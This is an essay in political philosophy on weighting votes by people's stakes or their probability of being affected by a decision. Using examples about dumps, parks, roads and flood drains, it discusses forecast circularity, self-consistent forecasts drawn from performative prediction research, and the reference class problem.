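Without information about stakes, any voting rule that doesn't use chance has unlimited distortion, even with two options. In one of Flanigan and colleagues' examples, a city votes on allowing taller buildings. A tenth of the residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, and each would gain 100 units from the change. The rest are homeowners, who would each gain 1 unit from blocking it. With equal votes the homeowners win, although the change would do about 11 times as much good as blocking it.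 Raising the renters' stakes would increase that ratio without limit.

When votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, the option with the most first-choice votes provides at least 1/m of the total benefit of the best option, where m is the number of options. The proof is short if a person's stake is the benefit she gets from her favourite. The winner has at least 1/m of the weighted votes, and everyone who voted for it receives her full stake, so it provides at least 1/m of the sum of all stakes. No option can provide more than that sum, so the best option provides at most m times as much as the winner.

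No rule that avoids chance can guarantee a distortion below m − 1. Suppose the voters split evenly among several favourites but all have the same second choice. Their rankings don't show whether they value that second choice nearly as much as their favourites or not at all. A rule that picks it may therefore elect an option nobody values, while a rule that picks one of the favourites may miss an option that would have pleased everyone. Most other popular voting rules can elect an option that nobody ranks first, so their distortion has no upper limit even with the right weights. Rules that use chance can reduce distortion to roughly the square root of m.

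Flanigan and colleagues also show that if officials overestimate some people's stakes relative to others' by a factor of at most δ, the distortion grows by at most a factor of δ. This applies to likelihood weights, which are expected stakes with the size of the effect left out. The largest possible effect of the plant is 2,000 times the smallest, so the result guarantees only that likelihood weights will do no more than 2,000 times worse than the best choice. They actually do about four times worse. The guarantee would be useful if the largest effect were only twice the smallest.

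### Why vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who know everyone's stakes still need a vote to work out the best option, because stakes give "the intensity but not the direction" of people's interests. In one of Azrieli's examples, a university department is deciding whether to hire someone, and colleagues in the candidate's field have the most to gain or lose. Anyone can identify those colleagues from a staff list, but the list doesn't show whether they want the candidate hired.

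This reply works less well for the plant. Nobody downwind wants to lose 1,000 units, so whoever estimated the losses already knows which side those people are on and can compare 10,100 with 2,500 without a vote. The same is true of floods, fouled wells and many other risks for which someone might propose likelihood weights. A weighted vote is more informative when officials can estimate the chance of an effect but not whether people would welcome it. For example, they may know that a new night bus has an 80 per cent chance of using a certain street, but only the residents know whether they would prefer the bus or a quieter street.

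Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think voting matters for reasons besides finding the best option. People have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognize them as able to do so. A calculation by officials would satisfy neither interest, even if it gave the right answer.

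## Whether probabilities remove the circularity

In the dump example, A had a 35 per cent chance of harm. That figure depended on an observer's forecast, made before officials had decided how much A's and B's votes would count, that the east site had a 70 per cent chance of winning. If officials now use the forecast to set likelihood weights, A gets 56 per cent of the vote. She wants the dump beside B's house, so she uses her majority to choose the west site, which means the east site had no chance of winning.

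Correcting the forecast doesn't help. If the observer lowers the east site's chance to zero, A is in no danger and gets no vote, so B decides alone and chooses the east site. If the observer then raises the chance to 100 per cent, A decides alone and chooses the west site again.

### The forecast inside each probability

With any number of options, a person's probability of being affected is the same kind of sum that gave A's 35 per cent:

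p = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₘaₘ

Here m is the number of options, q₁ is the probability that option 1 wins, and a₁ is the probability that option 1 will affect her if it does win. The a's don't depend on who votes, but the q's are a forecast of the vote, so they depend on how much each vote counts. Officials need a person's p to find her likelihood weight, the q's to find her p, and everyone's weights to find the q's.

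This is the original circularity again, except that it now affects how much each vote counts as well as who may vote.

An inclusion threshold has the same problem. If the threshold is 30 per cent, only A can vote under the observer's forecast, because B's chance of harm is 27 per cent. A then chooses the west site, which endangers only B. Expected stakes also have this problem if officials calculate them from a forecast of the vote, as in the earlier table that gave A 39 per cent and B 61 per cent.

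Probabilities do make one difference, because they turn the circularity into an equation that may have a solution. A solution would be a self-consistent forecast, meaning a forecast of the decision that stays correct after officials use it to set the voting weights. If officials can find one, they can set the weights and hold the vote, and nobody will have a reason to revise the forecast.

### Harms and benefits under majority rule

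An invented case with two groups of equal size, A and B, shows when such forecasts exist. Option x is certain to affect everyone in A and nobody in B, and option y is certain to do the reverse. The forecast probability that x is chosen is q, so each member of A has a weight of q and each member of B a weight of 1 − q. Everyone votes for the option that is better for her, and a fair coin settles ties.

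Suppose the effects are harms. Members of A vote for y, and members of B vote for x. If q is above one half, A has more weight and y wins. If q is below one half, B has more weight and x wins. In both cases the expected winner loses, because the people it would hurt have most of the votes. Even a forecast of 51 per cent for x is badly wrong, since x then has no chance of winning. The only correct forecast is one half, because the groups then have equal weight and the decision is left to the coin.

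That solution depends on how ties are settled. If a chairman settles them and always picks y, a forecast of one half is also wrong, and no self-consistent forecast exists. The dump example has a similar problem. A and B have equal weights when the east site's forecast chance is 64.3 per cent, because 0.643 × 0.5 and 0.357 × 0.9 are both about 0.32. But a fair coin would pick the east site 50 per cent of the time, so officials would need a tie-break that picks it 64.3 per cent of the time to make the forecast correct. A and B would then have equal votes, and the likelihood of being affected would change only the odds in the tie-break.

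Now suppose the effects are benefits, as with the park, so members of A vote for x and members of B vote for y. Whichever group people expect to win then gets most of the votes and wins. If q is 1, A has all the votes and x wins. If q is 0, B has all the votes and y wins. Both forecasts are correct. A forecast of one half is also correct if a coin settles the tie, but at 51 per cent A wins outright.

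This can happen even when the groups are very unequal in size. If A has 10 members and B has 90, a forecast of 95 per cent for x gives A a total weight of 9.5 and B a total of 4.5, so A outvotes B.

Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create a right to participate, but the benefit in the park case can also be described as a harm. The town could describe the same vote as a choice of which group will go without a park. On that description, x harms B by leaving it without one. Members of B then have a weight of q and members of A a weight of 1 − q, so the expected winner loses, as in the dump case. Changing only the description therefore turns forecasts that were bound to come true into forecasts that are bound to fail.

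### Drawing lots

Officials could avoid ties by drawing one person at random to decide, with each person's chance proportional to her weight. With harms, they draw a member of A, who chooses y, with probability q, and a member of B, who chooses x, with probability 1 − q. So x wins with probability 1 − q, which equals q only when q is one half.

With benefits, they draw a member of A with probability q, and she chooses x, so x wins with probability q. If the forecasters say 10 per cent, x has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and any other number they chose would be just as accurate.

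| | Self-consistent forecasts for harms | Self-consistent forecasts for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with a coin for ties | one half | 0, one half and 1 |
| Lottery | one half | every forecast |

The lottery result for benefits requires groups of exactly equal size. If A has 60 members and B has 40, the resulting odds of x are 1.5 times the forecast odds. A forecast of 50 per cent produces a 60 per cent chance, correcting the forecast to 60 per cent produces a 69 per cent chance, and further corrections move the chance towards 100 per cent. The only self-consistent forecasts are 0 and 100 per cent, and at 0 the larger group has no chance of being drawn.

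### When a self-consistent forecast must exist

Economists met a similar problem in published forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and therefore the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, describe two replies to this kind of argument, both published in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may attract voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a public forecast can come true as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

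Suppose there are two options, and let R(q) be the chance that x wins after officials have used the forecast q. If R(0) = 0 or R(1) = 1, that forecast is self-consistent. Otherwise R(0) is above 0 and R(1) is below 1, so if R is continuous, R(q) must equal q for some forecast in between. With more options, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. If the resulting probabilities depend continuously on the forecast, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one forecast is self-consistent.

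In the harms case, the lottery meets this condition because R(q) = 1 − q is continuous. Majority rule doesn't, because R(q) drops from 1 to 0 as q passes one half. Unless a fair coin breaks ties, R(q) goes from above q to below q without ever equalling q. Majority rule also jumps in the benefits case, but self-consistent forecasts still exist there, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary.

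Even a lottery can fail to be continuous. Suppose "build nothing" is on the ballot and everyone is sure it will win. Then nobody has any chance of being affected, so nobody can be drawn to choose it.

In a real election, officials don't know exactly who will turn out, so a small change in the weights shifts each side's chance of winning without a sudden jump. R is therefore continuous, which guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but R can still be very steep. Suppose each group has 10,000 members, each with an even chance of voting. In the harms case, raising the forecast from 50 to 51 per cent cuts x's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, so officials would have to be extremely precise to get the forecast right.

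The 1954 papers have drawn similar doubts. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel in 1995, think people's reactions to forecasts are so rarely continuous that the papers' result hardly ever applies. Likelihood weights are easier to defend on this point, since officials can choose a continuous method such as a lottery. But Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which cannot alter events. Likelihood weights don't have that way out, because a forecast that officials use to set them alters the outcome even if nobody else sees it.

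### Finding the forecast

Machine learning researchers have recently returned to the subject. In an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower may default will charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it fits the data that result from its own use at least as well as any other model would.

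*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a single forecast, stability and self-consistency are the same thing under every strictly proper scoring rule. Such rules, which include the usual ways of scoring accuracy, give a forecaster her best expected score only if she reports her true probabilities.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples has the same structure as the harms case under majority rule. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. No forecast is stable, and someone who keeps changing the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever, as the observer of the dump did.

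Perdomo and colleagues also prove that if predictions influence outcomes weakly enough, there is exactly one stable model and repeated correction leads to it. For a forecast scored by its squared error, this requires that a one-point change in the forecast always changes the outcome's chance by less than one percentage point, by at least some fixed margin. The lotteries between equal groups narrowly fail this condition because the chance changes by exactly one point. With harms, correcting a forecast of 70 per cent gives 30 per cent, and correcting that gives 70 per cent again.

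A lottery for the dump behaves in much the same way. The observer's forecast of 70 per cent gives the east site a 44 per cent chance, and a forecast of 44 per cent gives it a 70 per cent chance. The self-consistent forecast is 57.3 per cent, and the observer can reach it almost exactly by averaging the old forecast with the corrected one twice. The original forecast gave A 56 per cent of the chances and B 44, whereas the self-consistent one gives A 43 and B 57, so checking the forecast for consistency changes which of them has the larger share.

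Officials could weaken the forecast's influence by giving out half the chances equally and half by likelihood. With two equal groups, a one-point change in the forecast would then change the outcome's chance by half a point. The only self-consistent forecast would be one half, for both benefits and harms. But everyone would have the same chance of being drawn at that forecast, so officials could have given out all the chances equally.

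When influence is strong, stable models can be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once influence even slightly exceeds the limit in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient general method exists for finding such equilibria. The difficulty arises when a model has many parameters, so it shouldn't affect a town with two sites and one unknown probability. It could matter to anyone setting weights for thousands of connected decisions at once.

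Randomizing avoids both the difficulty and the need for continuity. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that picking at random among the models produced by a "no-regret" method is approximately stable, however the predictions influence the outcomes. Over many rounds, such a method does about as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. The approximation improves with more rounds. The result is of little use to a town that sites one dump, and in a yearly budget vote the early, inaccurate forecasts would already have decided real budgets.

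Randomizing may also make forecasts accurate only on average when they set voting weights. In the harms case with a chairman who always breaks ties for y, officials could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. Option x would win after the lower forecast and lose after the higher one, so it would win half the time, matching the average forecast of 50 per cent. But anyone who saw which forecast the coin had selected would know the result of the vote.

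### Whether a self-consistent forecast justifies the weights

If officials find a self-consistent forecast, a defender of likelihood weights could say that each person's vote then matches her true chance of being affected, which is all the proposal was meant to achieve. The forecast would have come from officials and not from a vote, but that would be no objection, since the rules of a first vote have to come from something other than a vote, as Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson's example of the monarch showed.

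But if the forecast gives A a 100% chance of getting the park, officials can offer the members of B only a circular explanation. B has no votes because the park won't affect B, and the park won't affect B because B has no votes. Unsuitable ground beside B would be an independent reason to expect A to get the park. The forecast gives no such reason, and the opposite forecast would have been just as accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that people see after using one never contradict it. The members of B are in that position, because the vote will confirm the forecast and would have done so even if the forecasters had chosen the winner at random.

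Paying forecasters for accuracy wouldn't help. If they lose points for squared error, they lose nothing by announcing a certain win for either A or B, but 0.25 by announcing one half, the only forecast that treats the groups alike. A forecaster who belongs to A could predict victory for A, collect the full reward and get the park as well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of doing well "steering", as opposed to learning how things already are.

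When only one forecast is self-consistent, forecasters cannot choose the winner in this way, but the result may still be bad. Suppose option x would harm 90 people and option y would harm 10 others, equally badly. With equal votes, the ninety win, y goes ahead and 10 people suffer. In a lottery with likelihood weights, the only self-consistent forecast gives x a 25 per cent chance and y a 75 per cent chance. Each of the ten therefore has three times the weight of each of the ninety, and on average 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30 people suffer.

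A lottery with equal weights would also give the ten people a 10 per cent chance of escape, and on average only 18 people would suffer. If a defender thinks the ten deserve a better chance than that, the reason would have to be something other than the accuracy of the forecast.

Work on performative prediction has found the same gap between being accurate and being good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can have the largest prediction error of any model when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event's probability is always one percentage point closer to one half than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly one half makes the probability a point higher. Choosing at random between one half and a number just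 above it produces forecasts that are right on average, with a squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting that the event certainly won't happen would give it a probability of 1%, so the squared error would be only 0.01.

A self-consistent forecast therefore shows that a set of likelihood weights doesn't contradict itself, but not that the people with more votes ought to have them.

### Comparing the options with each other

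Officials do not need to forecast the vote if they weight each person by how much that person's expected harm differs between the options. The east site would give A a 50 per cent chance of a fouled well and the west site would give her none, a difference of 50 points. For B the difference is 90 points. If the harms are equally serious, A gets 36 per cent of the vote and B gets 64 per cent, whichever site people expect to win. If A would lose $1,000 and B would lose $2,000, their expected stakes are $500 and $1,800, so A gets 22 per cent and B gets 78 per cent.

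The formula for p contained both the chance that an option wins and the chance that it affects someone if it wins. This method keeps only the chances of the consequences, which are all that the voting theorem requires. With the two equal groups, everyone now has the same weight, whether the effects are harms or benefits. The weights are also the same whether the town describes the vote as choosing who gets a park or who goes without, because the difference between having a park and not having one is the same. If x would harm 90 people and y would harm 10, the 90 win and y goes ahead.

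Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes as differences of this kind. They point out that stakes settle two questions that democratic theorists usually treat separately. The demos consists of everyone with a stake, and the size of each person's stake determines their share of the vote.

The circularity goes away because officials compare the options, which they could do even if every consequence were certain. Probabilities are still needed to handle risky consequences, but they don't solve the boundary problem.

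Pure likelihood weights are also awkward to define by comparing what would happen to a person under each option. Suppose a town must choose between two road layouts, and each has a 50 per cent chance of flooding Vera's cellar. If the same storms would flood it under both layouts, the choice makes no difference to her. If the two risks are independent, there is a 50 per cent chance that only one layout would flood it. If each layout would flood it in exactly the cases where the other would keep it dry, the choice is certain to matter. Officials therefore cannot work out how likely the choice is to affect her from the chance of a flood under each layout alone. They can work out her expected stake, which is zero in all three cases because her prospects are equally good under both layouts.

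Later decisions can also make the probabilities depend on a forecast of voting. The risk to A's well from the east site may depend on whether next year's council pays for a waterproof lining, and that may depend on who votes next year. If this year's vote can bind next year's council, officials could put "east site with lining" and "east site without lining" on the ballot as separate options.

### Three or more options

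Each pair of options needs its own set of weights. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so three sites need 3 sets and ten sites need 45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this could be tedious and suggest treating their principle as a guide where officials can't apply it in full.

A single weight for each person would be simpler, but it can give the wrong result. Suppose 60 people live beside an east site, 40 beside a west site and 100 beside a north site, and a dump does 1 unit of harm to each of its neighbours. The west site would also do 0.1 units of harm to each northern resident, because lorries would pass their houses. If each person has a separate weight for each pair of sites, the west site beats the east site. The 60 eastern residents outvote everyone else by 60 to 50, since the 100 northern residents have only 10 units of weight between them. The west site also beats the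 north site, and it does the least total harm.

If each person gets one weight, equal to the largest difference between any two sites for her, everyone's weight is 1, because the northern residents would lose a whole unit if the dump came to them. They can use their full weight in the choice between east and west, where they have little at stake, and the east site wins 140 to 60.

Reducing the northern residents' weight because the north site is very unlikely to win requires a forecast of the vote, which brings back the circularity. Officials must therefore either calculate separate weights for every pair of sites or accept a single weight that will sometimes be wrong. Either way, they have to treat the list of sites as fixed, because adding a site can add people to the electorate.

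## Ways to set the probabilities before the decision

Officials who want a single weight for each person, instead of one for each pair of options, need a way to handle each option's chance of winning. Under any method, they also have to estimate how likely each option is to affect people.

### Treating every option as equally likely

The simplest rule assumes that every option on the ballot has the same chance of winning. Officials then need only a list of options and, for each person, the chance that each option would affect her. In the dump example, each site has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so A's probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent and B's is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent. A gets 36 per cent of the vote and B gets 64 per cent, the same shares as when officials compared the two sites directly.

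The two methods can disagree once more options are listed. Suppose a new road will run past either A's house or B's, and is certain to affect whoever lives beside it. Each route has a chance of one half, so A and B each have half the vote. Now suppose the road past B's house could use either of two sites a few metres apart. There are then three options, each with a chance of one third, and two of them affect B. B therefore gets two thirds of the vote and A gets one third, although the risk to each of them hasn't changed. Ten sites beside B's house would give B 91 per cent of the vote.

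The rule favours people near options that come in many versions, and whoever writes the ballot can exploit this. Since B doesn't want the road, an engineer who would like it to go past A's house only has to list more sites beside B's. (Adding "build nothing" has no effect on the shares, because it lowers both people's probabilities in the same proportion.)

Officials could count options that affect the same people as one option. That works for the two sites beside B's house, unless one of them would also take a corner of a third neighbour's garden. Officials would then have to decide whether that is enough to make that site a separate option, and they can't settle this by assuming that all options are equally likely.

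### Forecasting a provisional vote

Officials could instead poll a provisional electorate, such as every adult in the town with one vote each, to forecast what it would choose, and use that forecast to set the weights for the real vote. They would need a list of people to ask. This method avoids the circularity because the provisional votes are equal whatever the forecast is, but the forecast usually won't be self-consistent.

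For example, suppose 60 people live beside one route and 40 beside the other, and nobody wants the road. In a provisional vote with equal weights, the 60 would send it past the 40. Even if officials are only 70 per cent sure of that outcome, the total weight in the real vote is 0.7 × 40 = 28 for the 40 and 0.3 × 60 = 18 for the 60, so the 40 send the road past the 60 instead. This rule favours the people who would lose the provisional vote when the options are harms, and those who would win it when the options are benefits.

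The choice of provisional electorate matters for the same reason. A town that polls only its own residents will probably find that they want the dump just across the boundary, so the neighbouring village will get most of the weight. If the vote is about a park instead, the villagers will get almost no weight.

The forecast also depends on whether officials expect neighbours to think alike. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017) finds that the fair weights for representatives depend critically on how much opinions differ within constituencies compared with between them. Two officials could therefore poll the same people, make different assumptions about this and arrive at different weights.

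### Leaving out the chance of winning

Another rule takes each person's highest probability of being affected under any option. It needs no forecast, and adding sites beside B's house doesn't change B's weight, because B's highest probability is 100 per cent with one site or with ten. But a single far-fetched option gives everyone near it a large weight in the choice between the realistic options. The rule also favours people whom every option would affect in the same way. If both routes would be equally noisy for a third neighbour, C, she gets a full weight although she has no reason to care which one is chosen.

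Comparing the options in pairs gives C no weight, since her prospects are the same under both. Extra sites don't increase B's weight. A and B have equal weights whenever A's route is compared with one of B's, and neither has any weight in the choice between B's two sites. This method gives the most weight to people whose prospects differ most between the two options. It also takes the most work, because officials need an estimate for every person under every option.

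An argument about justifying risks lends it some support. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) holds that an action shouldn't become more or less justifiable because of what the decision-maker ends up doing. Something similar seems true of votes. B's claim to a say about the road shouldn't shrink because officials expect the road to go past A.

### Using ranges

Officials may be unable to defend a single figure if, for example, they know only that the east site has between a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of fouling A's well. Giving a range is more honest, but they still have to turn it into a number of votes. If they use the top of each range, they favour people whose risks haven't been studied, because an unsurveyed well has a range of 0 to 100 per cent. If they use the bottom, the owner of that well gets no vote.

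Giving two people equal votes whenever their probability ranges overlap, and otherwise giving more to the person with the higher range, can lead to a contradiction. Suppose A's range is 10 to 30 per cent, B's is 20 to 50 and C's is 40 to 60. A's range overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, so all three should have equal votes. But A's and C's ranges don't overlap, so C should have more than A.

Ranges are more useful for checking whether precision matters. In the power plant example, the customers had a total expected stake of 2,500. If p is the chance that the plant harms a given person downwind, its opponents have a total expected stake of 100 + 10,000 × 1,000 × p, which is more than 2,500 whenever p is above 0.024 per cent. Officials who knew only that p was between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent could therefore predict that the plant would lose.

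### One house with three flood risks

These rules all use estimates of how likely an option is to affect a particular person, and those estimates depend on which people officials compare her with. Suppose a town is voting on a storm drain that would keep Irene's house dry, so the drain affects her only if her house would otherwise flood in the next big storm. The last such storm flooded 3 per cent of the houses in her district, 20 per cent of the houses as low-lying as hers, and 1 per cent of the houses with raised floors like hers. All three figures are accurate, but her likelihood weight is twenty times larger if officials use elevation than if they use building type.

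This is the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of harm, and it is unclear which group's rate to use for Irene. Officials could look only at low-lying houses with raised floors in her district, but there may be just four. If one of the four flooded, they would put her risk at 25 per cent, but they would have put it at zero if that house's owner had laid sandbags in time. Adding more details eventually leaves a group that contains only Irene's house. Its rate of flooding will be either 0 or 100 per cent, and nobody will know which until after the storm, so officials are back to the "actually affected" reading.

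Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also arises for accounts of probability that don't treat probabilities as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating the figure as a credence, which is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen, doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which facts should constrain the credence. For example, an official who is 20 per cent confident that Irene's house will flood has presumably given more weight to its elevation than to its floors.

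A person's prospects can depend on what we call her, as Mahtani (2017) pointed out in *The ex ante pareto principle*. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, also by Mahtani, gives the example of a doctor who is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that would be worth 10 units of well-being to either of them. The doctor plans to give it to whoever arrives first. Each seems equally likely to do so, so each can expect 5 units. The receptionist then tells the doctor that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late, but the doctor doesn't know which of them is Alice. Ms Smith can now expect 10 units and Ms Jones none, while Alice and Belinda, who are the same two people, can still expect 5 each.

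The total is 10 either way, and only its distribution changes. If the patients' votes depended on their chance of getting the medicine, Alice and Belinda would have equal votes, but Ms Smith would have all of them and Ms Jones none. Mahtani rejects picking one set of descriptions as correct, because that is itself an important moral choice. The town's choice between "a house in this district" and "a low-lying house" is one too, even if an engineer makes it.

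### Which kind of probability could justify a smaller say

Suppose there may be a crack in the rock under the east site that leads straight to A's well. A geologist who can't see the rock might put the risk to the well at 50 per cent, but that is only her credence. The physical chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows, is close to 100 per cent if the crack is there and close to zero if it isn't. A third probability is the one supported by the public evidence, which A and everyone else can inspect and challenge.

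Steuwer argues for using physical chance. In one example, a doctor has to give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know who has which. Any treatment that helps one will harm the other, though their interests seem to coincide because their prospects are identical as far as the doctor knows. Steuwer thinks the doctor should weigh the interests of "the patient with disease x" against those of "the patient with disease y". Similarly, if a crack leads to exactly one of two wells, one owner faces almost all the danger, even if officials put each owner's risk at 50 per cent.

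But officials can't send a ballot paper to "whoever lives above the crack" without knowing who that is, even though they can consider that person when they choose a site. The philosopher Johann Frick, whose view Steuwer rejects, holds that if it is impossible or too burdensome to find out who will suffer, we should treat the case as one in which many people each face a small risk. His view is better suited to drawing up an electoral roll. Steuwer's argument still has some force when a crack would be easy to find. Officials can hardly justify halving A's vote because of doubts about the rock that a cheap test would have settled.

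An official's personal estimate is the hardest probability to defend. If Irene gets a twentieth of a vote because the town clerk feels 95 per cent sure that the decision won't affect her, she has no evidence or calculation to check, and another clerk might have given her half a vote.

Whether this matters depends on why being affected should give someone a say. If the reason is welfare, a clerk's private estimate might be good enough if it is accurate, because only the results count. If the reason is self-government, Irene should be able to examine the grounds for giving her less say than her neighbour. The main argument for likelihood weights starts from autonomy, so it needs probabilities based on public evidence.

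Even these justify less than they seem to. Steuwer cites the philosopher John Broome's remark that people who don't get a scarce good have more to complain about if they never had a chance of getting it. Suppose the public evidence puts the risk to A's well at 5 per cent, so A gets a small vote, and the dump then turns out to sit on a hidden crack. Officials can't tell her that she had a 95 per cent chance of escaping, because she had none. They can only tell her that they used the best evidence anyone had, that she was free to dispute it, and that she would have had a larger vote if it had shown a higher risk. That may justify giving her less say than a neighbour in obvious danger, but it seems a poor reason to give her almost none.

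### When new evidence arrives

The weights change as public evidence changes. Suppose the evidence puts the risk at 50 per cent for both wells, so A and B have equal votes. A survey of the west site is equally likely to find sand, which would raise B's risk to 90 per cent, or clay, which would lower it to 10 per cent. If it finds sand, B will have 64 per cent of the vote, and if it finds clay, A will have 83 per cent. The survey therefore determines which of them chooses the site, but only if the results come out before officials fix the weights.

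Research doesn't favour either side if everyone always sees the results. B's risk after the survey will average 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 per cent, the same as before. But a firm that wants the west site could bias the estimate by commissioning the survey and publishing the results only if they show clay. Half the time B's public risk estimate would fall to 10 per cent, and half the time it would stay at 50, so it would average 30 per cent.

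This trick works only if nobody knows about the survey. If people know that the firm has finished it, the firm's silence is evidence that it found sand, and B's figure should rise to 90 per cent. A town with likelihood weights would therefore need a public register of surveys, including those that private firms commission. The register wouldn't stop rich residents from paying for research into the dangers to their own homes while nobody looked into the dangers to poorer people's homes.

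Fixing the weights early leaves less time for such tactics, but the weights may be out of date by the time of the vote. Voters could still use later evidence to decide which site they preferred. Fixing the weights late would make them match the evidence better, but people would fight over how every report published in the last few weeks should affect voting power. Either way, the town would do best to set the interval between fixing the weights and voting in a standing rule, before anyone knows what the next vote will be about. Otherwise people will argue for whichever date gives them more votes.

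### Rough public categories

A defender of likelihood weights can reasonably reply that nobody needs exact probabilities. The town could divide people into three or four bands, by distance from the site or height above the river, and publish a weight for each band. Residents could find their band on a map, and a new survey would rarely move anyone to a different one. The errors would also be limited. Flanigan and colleagues' result about mistaken stakes implies that the worst-case distortion would at most double if the effects are equally large and the risks within each band differ by no more than a factor of two.

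*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* gives this reply some support. It argues that purely statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for one individual, but can efficiently minimize it when people make predictions about many individuals at once. If everyone in a band wants the same thing, the town only needs the band's total weight to be right, not each resident's.

A band causes problems when it contains people on opposite sides. Suppose Irene's district has 1,000 houses, each with one voter. A hollow contains 150 of them, and each has a 20 per cent chance of flooding unless the town builds the drain. The other 850 are on a slope where the drain would release its water, and each has a 2 per cent chance of flooding if the town builds it. If the whole district is one band, everyone has the same weight and the drain loses by 850 to 150. Accurate weights would total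 30 for the hollow and 17 for the slope, so the drain would win. On average, it would save 30 houses from flooding and flood 17 others.

Two bands, one for the hollow and one for the slope, would be enough to correct this. The categories can therefore be very rough, as long as they separate groups with opposing interests and very different risks. But people on the slope, who outnumber those in the hollow by more than five to one, would have a strong incentive to argue for a single band.

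Governments have weighted votes by simple categories. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland in which people had from 1 to 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors. The top two classes, between 13 and 20 per cent of adult men, could therefore dominate the result. Supporters of such systems argued, among other things, that public decisions had more effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz finds this argument consistent with the all-affected principle, but also calls the systems instruments of class domination. Tax payments are easy to check, but they were not a fair measure of how much public decisions affected people.

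Lagerspetz also objects more generally to unequal votes. He argues that any such scheme assumes people already agree on what the issues are, whose interests are at stake, how large the effects would be and how to balance them fairly, although most political disputes are about these things. He cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks people accept majority rule because it is mechanical, and that a method requiring judgement would revive the original dispute. Bands can make the method partly mechanical, since anyone can measure a house's height above the river, but people would still disagree about whether to use height, distance or building type.

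Hultin Rosenberg's test of foreseeable consequences uses no numbers, but it leads to similar disputes over what counts as foreseeable. Courts have long used foreseeability to decide who is liable for harm. Witt and Savige (2023) report in *Foreseeability Conventions* that critics have complained for more than a century that judges can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how they describe the events.

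The reply works best where suitable categories already exist for another purpose. Suppose the town had drawn a flood map for building permits years before anyone proposed the drain. The map might be crude, but people in the hollow and on the slope would at least know that nobody had drawn it to win this vote.

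## Small risks, large populations and the people who are harmed

Even if officials had an accurate probability for everyone, giving people votes in proportion to it might be unfair. A huge number of people at tiny risk could outvote a small group facing certain harm, and someone the decision eventually harms might have had almost no vote.

### Eight billion people at one in a million

In an invented example, the world votes on whether to build an asteroid-tracking station on an island. Building it would certainly displace the 1,000 islanders, but it would spare each of the other eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of losing their home. If votes are weighted by the probability of being affected, the islanders have 1,000 votes and everyone else has 8,000 in total, so the station goes ahead. Each islander's vote counts a million times as much as anyone else's, but the islanders still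 lose whenever more than a billion other people share the risk. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend unequal votes partly to protect minorities from majorities with little at stake, but that protection fails when the majority is large enough.

The result is easier to defend than it looks because, on average, the station saves 8,000 homes and causes the loss of 1,000. The losses are of the same kind, so comparing expected stakes leads to the same result.

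But under expected stakes, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a home counts the same as a certain loss one-millionth as bad. If losing a home is as bad as losing $100,000, the islanders would also lose 8 to 1 to a station that saved everyone else ten cents each.

Steuwer discusses an example of this kind from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. It seems clear that we should rescue him however many people are watching. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, explains why. It holds that an act is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which we test by comparing people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. A weighted vote does add complaints up,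 so if the shocks were a million times as bad as missing part of the match, any audience above a million would outvote him.

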